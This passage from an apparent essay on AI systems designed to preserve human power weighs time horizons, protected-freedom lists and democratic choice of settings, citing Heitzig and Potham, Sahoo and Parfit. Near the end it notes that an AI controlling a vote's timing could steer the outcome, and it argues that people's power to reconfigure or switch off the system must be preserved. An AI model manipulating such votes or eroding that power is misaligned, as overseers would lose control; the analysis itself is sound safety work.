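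This protection suits a system that makes many small, reversible decisions but works badly for a single decision that affects everyone. At a 10-year horizon, the programme scores 1 bit less than leaving things alone. With β = 1, a system that chose in proportion to 2^score would still start the programme a third of the time. If it made the choice again every year and couldn't stop the programme once it had begun, it would have a 98% chance of starting it within ten years.

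A higher β would make such accidents rarer, but it would make the system rely more on a score that may be wrong. A designer could reduce the problem by making inaction the default and allowing random choice only among reversible actions. The system would then need to predict which actions are reversible, which is hard over a century.

### Lists of protected freedoms

A list of freedoms that the system must never take away would work without a discount rate or an exchange rate between kinds of bits. If the list included freedom from compulsory service, the system could not start the programme, whatever its horizon. Heitzig and Potham use a similar idea, that everyone has some minimal rights, to defend their strong protection of the least powerful.

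Unlike an explicit right, which would hold however many people stood to gain, their formula guarantees this protection only against gains to a limited number of people. They prove that no gain to k other people who also have 1 bit each can offset taking a person's last bit of power, provided that k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, the example value in the 2025 paper, the guarantee covers gains to only one other person. Covering gains to 8 billion others would require a ξ of about 33.

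However, Heitzig and Potham object that a list of freedoms is difficult to compile and that a system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. For a civilization, a more serious objection is that the list would preserve only the freedoms people can name today. Few lists written in 1900 would have mentioned control over personal data. Sahoo warns that values built into governing systems can outlast the moral views of the people who chose them. A listed freedom can also lose its value, as the right to vote would if elected governments no longer decided anything.

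### Leaving the choice to a political process

People could instead choose the horizon, the floors and the protected freedoms through elections, parliaments or citizens' assemblies, and change them later. An advantage over a fixed formula is that those who live with the settings can object to them. A society could also use different settings for different purposes, such as a long horizon for nuclear waste and a short one for traffic.

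As Parfit replied to the argument from democracy, a vote can settle what a government may do without showing that the majority is right to care less about the future. People born after the vote will live with the result but have no say in it.

The strongest objection is that people in a political process judge the options from their present situation, with values and institutions that earlier choices shaped. Suppose voters discount the future at 10% a year and count both kinds of options. They would reject the programme at the start, when only 15% of the weight lies beyond its end. If someone had started it anyway, the same voters would choose in year 10 to finish it, because 39% of the weight would then lie beyond its end. The result depends on when the vote takes place, so an AI system that controlled the timing could get either answer.

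People may also be losing the process itself. Sahoo points out that procedures for contesting AI decisions need expertise and institutions that may have withered by the time people need them most. If collective options have fallen from 5 bits to 2, voters can choose among only 4 of the original 32 outcomes, and they may not know what the other 28 were.

Regular reviews would help, as would rules that stop the system from influencing the vote or setting its date. But a review is useful only if people can still act on its result, so the state description would have to treat people's power to change the system's settings or switch it off as an outcome worth preserving. People would have to choose that description early, while they still had the power to enforce their choice.
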